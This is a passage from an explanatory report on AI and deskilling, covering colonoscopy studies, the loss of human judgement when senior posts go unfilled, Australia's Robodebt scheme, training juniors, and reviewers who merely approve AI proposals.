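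The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational and compared two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload might have caused doctors to miss more even without AI.

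A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
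|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's skill changed significantly from before AI use to after it. The trial could have missed a moderate loss, because the range of uncertainty for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

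The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors still had AI on some days, so they may have become less watchful on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors no longer had AI at all and knew they had to rely on themselves. A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is possible but unproven. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study, and warns that changes in the patients or the season could explain the fall there.

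### When the lapsed post carried judgement

Leaving a post unfilled can also remove human judgement immediately. To document a case, researchers would have to show that a person had made certain decisions, that the employer did not replace that person when they left, and that an AI then made those decisions, either formally or in practice. Payroll records and job advertisements cannot show this because they don't record decisions.

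The closest examples among companies are two firms in Anthropic's interviews. At the firm that planned to hire far fewer document reviewers, people still review documents, so AI has taken over part of the checking but not the final approval. At the firm that decided it could do without junior analysts, executives still make the business decisions. But an analyst also makes many small choices, such as which customers to exclude or how to handle missing figures. When an executive asks an AI instead, the AI makes those choices unless the executive thinks to specify them.

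The Korean start-up fits less well because the founder dismissed the juniors, and senior engineers still judge the code. None of the three examples shows an employer handing over a whole decision because a post became vacant.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, is a warning about removing human checks, though it did not involve modern AI or unfilled posts. The government used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records. Officials had previously looked into discrepancies themselves. Under the scheme, the software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, and the government demanded repayment unless the person could prove the result wrong. Many people with irregular earnings received demands for money they did not owe. In 2020 the government agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

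Robodebt shows that removing human judgement from routine casework can do serious harm, even when each decision seems small. There is too little evidence to estimate, even roughly, how often this happens when officials retire and nobody replaces them. A public body could start gathering this evidence by recording, for each type of decision, how many officials handle it, how many cases AI settles without them, and how often they change the AI's proposed decision.

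### Seniors who direct more work

However, a profession may need fewer seniors if AI helps each of them do more. In the earlier example, 800 seniors could handle as many decisions as 1,000 if each handled 25% more. They would have thirty years to reach that level, which requires an improvement of only about 0.75% a year.

However, AI also increases the amount of work that needs checking. One of the Korean engineers said that AI had made code very easy to write, but that verifying it still took a lot of effort. If the amount of code doubled while the number of seniors fell by a fifth, each would have to check two and a half times as much. Without much better tools, they would have to accept more of it unread.

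AI could increase the number of juniors who learn from the best experts if it freed those experts to run more projects. Suppose a partner in a consultancy runs one project with four juniors, and AI takes over the work of two, so that each project needs only two juniors. If the partner still runs one project, two juniors learn from the partner. If the partner runs two projects, four do, and with three projects, six do.

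Whether a partner can run three projects depends on how they spend their time. If each junior takes up a quarter of the partner's time, the partner can never supervise more than four juniors, however little attention the AI needs. In Ide's model, the total number of juniors rises only if AI reduces the supervision each project needs by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of juniors each project needs. He thinks the falls in junior employment at firms that use AI suggest that AI is not yet doing this.

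### Training that no longer depends on routine work

Employers could also stop relying on routine work to train people. One engineer told Yu and Moon how her team does this. A newcomer starts with a trivial change, such as adding a missing full stop, and takes it through review and release. The tasks then get larger and come with fewer instructions, until the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and solve it.

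AI could do some of the teaching. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial in which 54 people learned to solve programming problems with one of three AI systems. Those using a structured tutor, which made them attempt problems on their own, improved more than those using an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to teach. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows only that some ways of using AI teach better than others.

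Employers would also need to find out which juniors had learned anything. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests where supervisors prevent AI use. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and screening out those who used it instead of practising. An employer could ask juniors to do some work without AI before making them responsible for checking AI's work.

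Aviation and nuclear power have kept up skills that would otherwise fade with automation. Yu and Moon point out that the American aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand, and that nuclear operators must train regularly in simulators. But a single error in these industries can kill many people, and they are heavily regulated, whereas no regulator tells consultancies to train analysts.

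Kellogg Insight lists ways to keep training worthwhile for employers. Trainees could accept lower pay for some years after training, governments could subsidise the posts, or universities could teach people enough to be worth more than AI from their first day at work. Rayo prefers the third option, but it assumes that universities can teach judgement that people have mostly gained at work. In Rost and Stephany's experiment, German managers were less inclined to choose AI over a junior when the work required judgement, which is mildly encouraging.

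None of this helps people whom no employer hires, unless the training takes place outside the firm. The training also has to start before the shortage appears. If firms expect AI to take over senior work as well, they have little reason to pay for training. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as anticipatory disinvestment.

### People who only approve what AI proposes

A person can hold a post without making the decisions. Suppose an AI proposes answers in 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer who studies each case and catches 80% of the errors lets 100 through. A reviewer who approves almost everything and catches 10% lets 450 through. Leaving the second reviewer's post empty would let through only 50 more errors, so very little human judgement would be lost.

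A reviewer needs enough time to read the case, enough knowledge to see what is wrong with it, and the authority to refuse. A filled post may not provide all three, so counts of filled posts can overstate how much people still decide. This also weakens the case for protecting every post that involves approval. Someone who learned the job by approving AI's proposals may lack the knowledge, which makes the weak error-finding scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worrying.

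A reviewer who approves nearly all of an AI's work may have stopped thinking, or the AI may usually be right. Employers can test this by adding cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.
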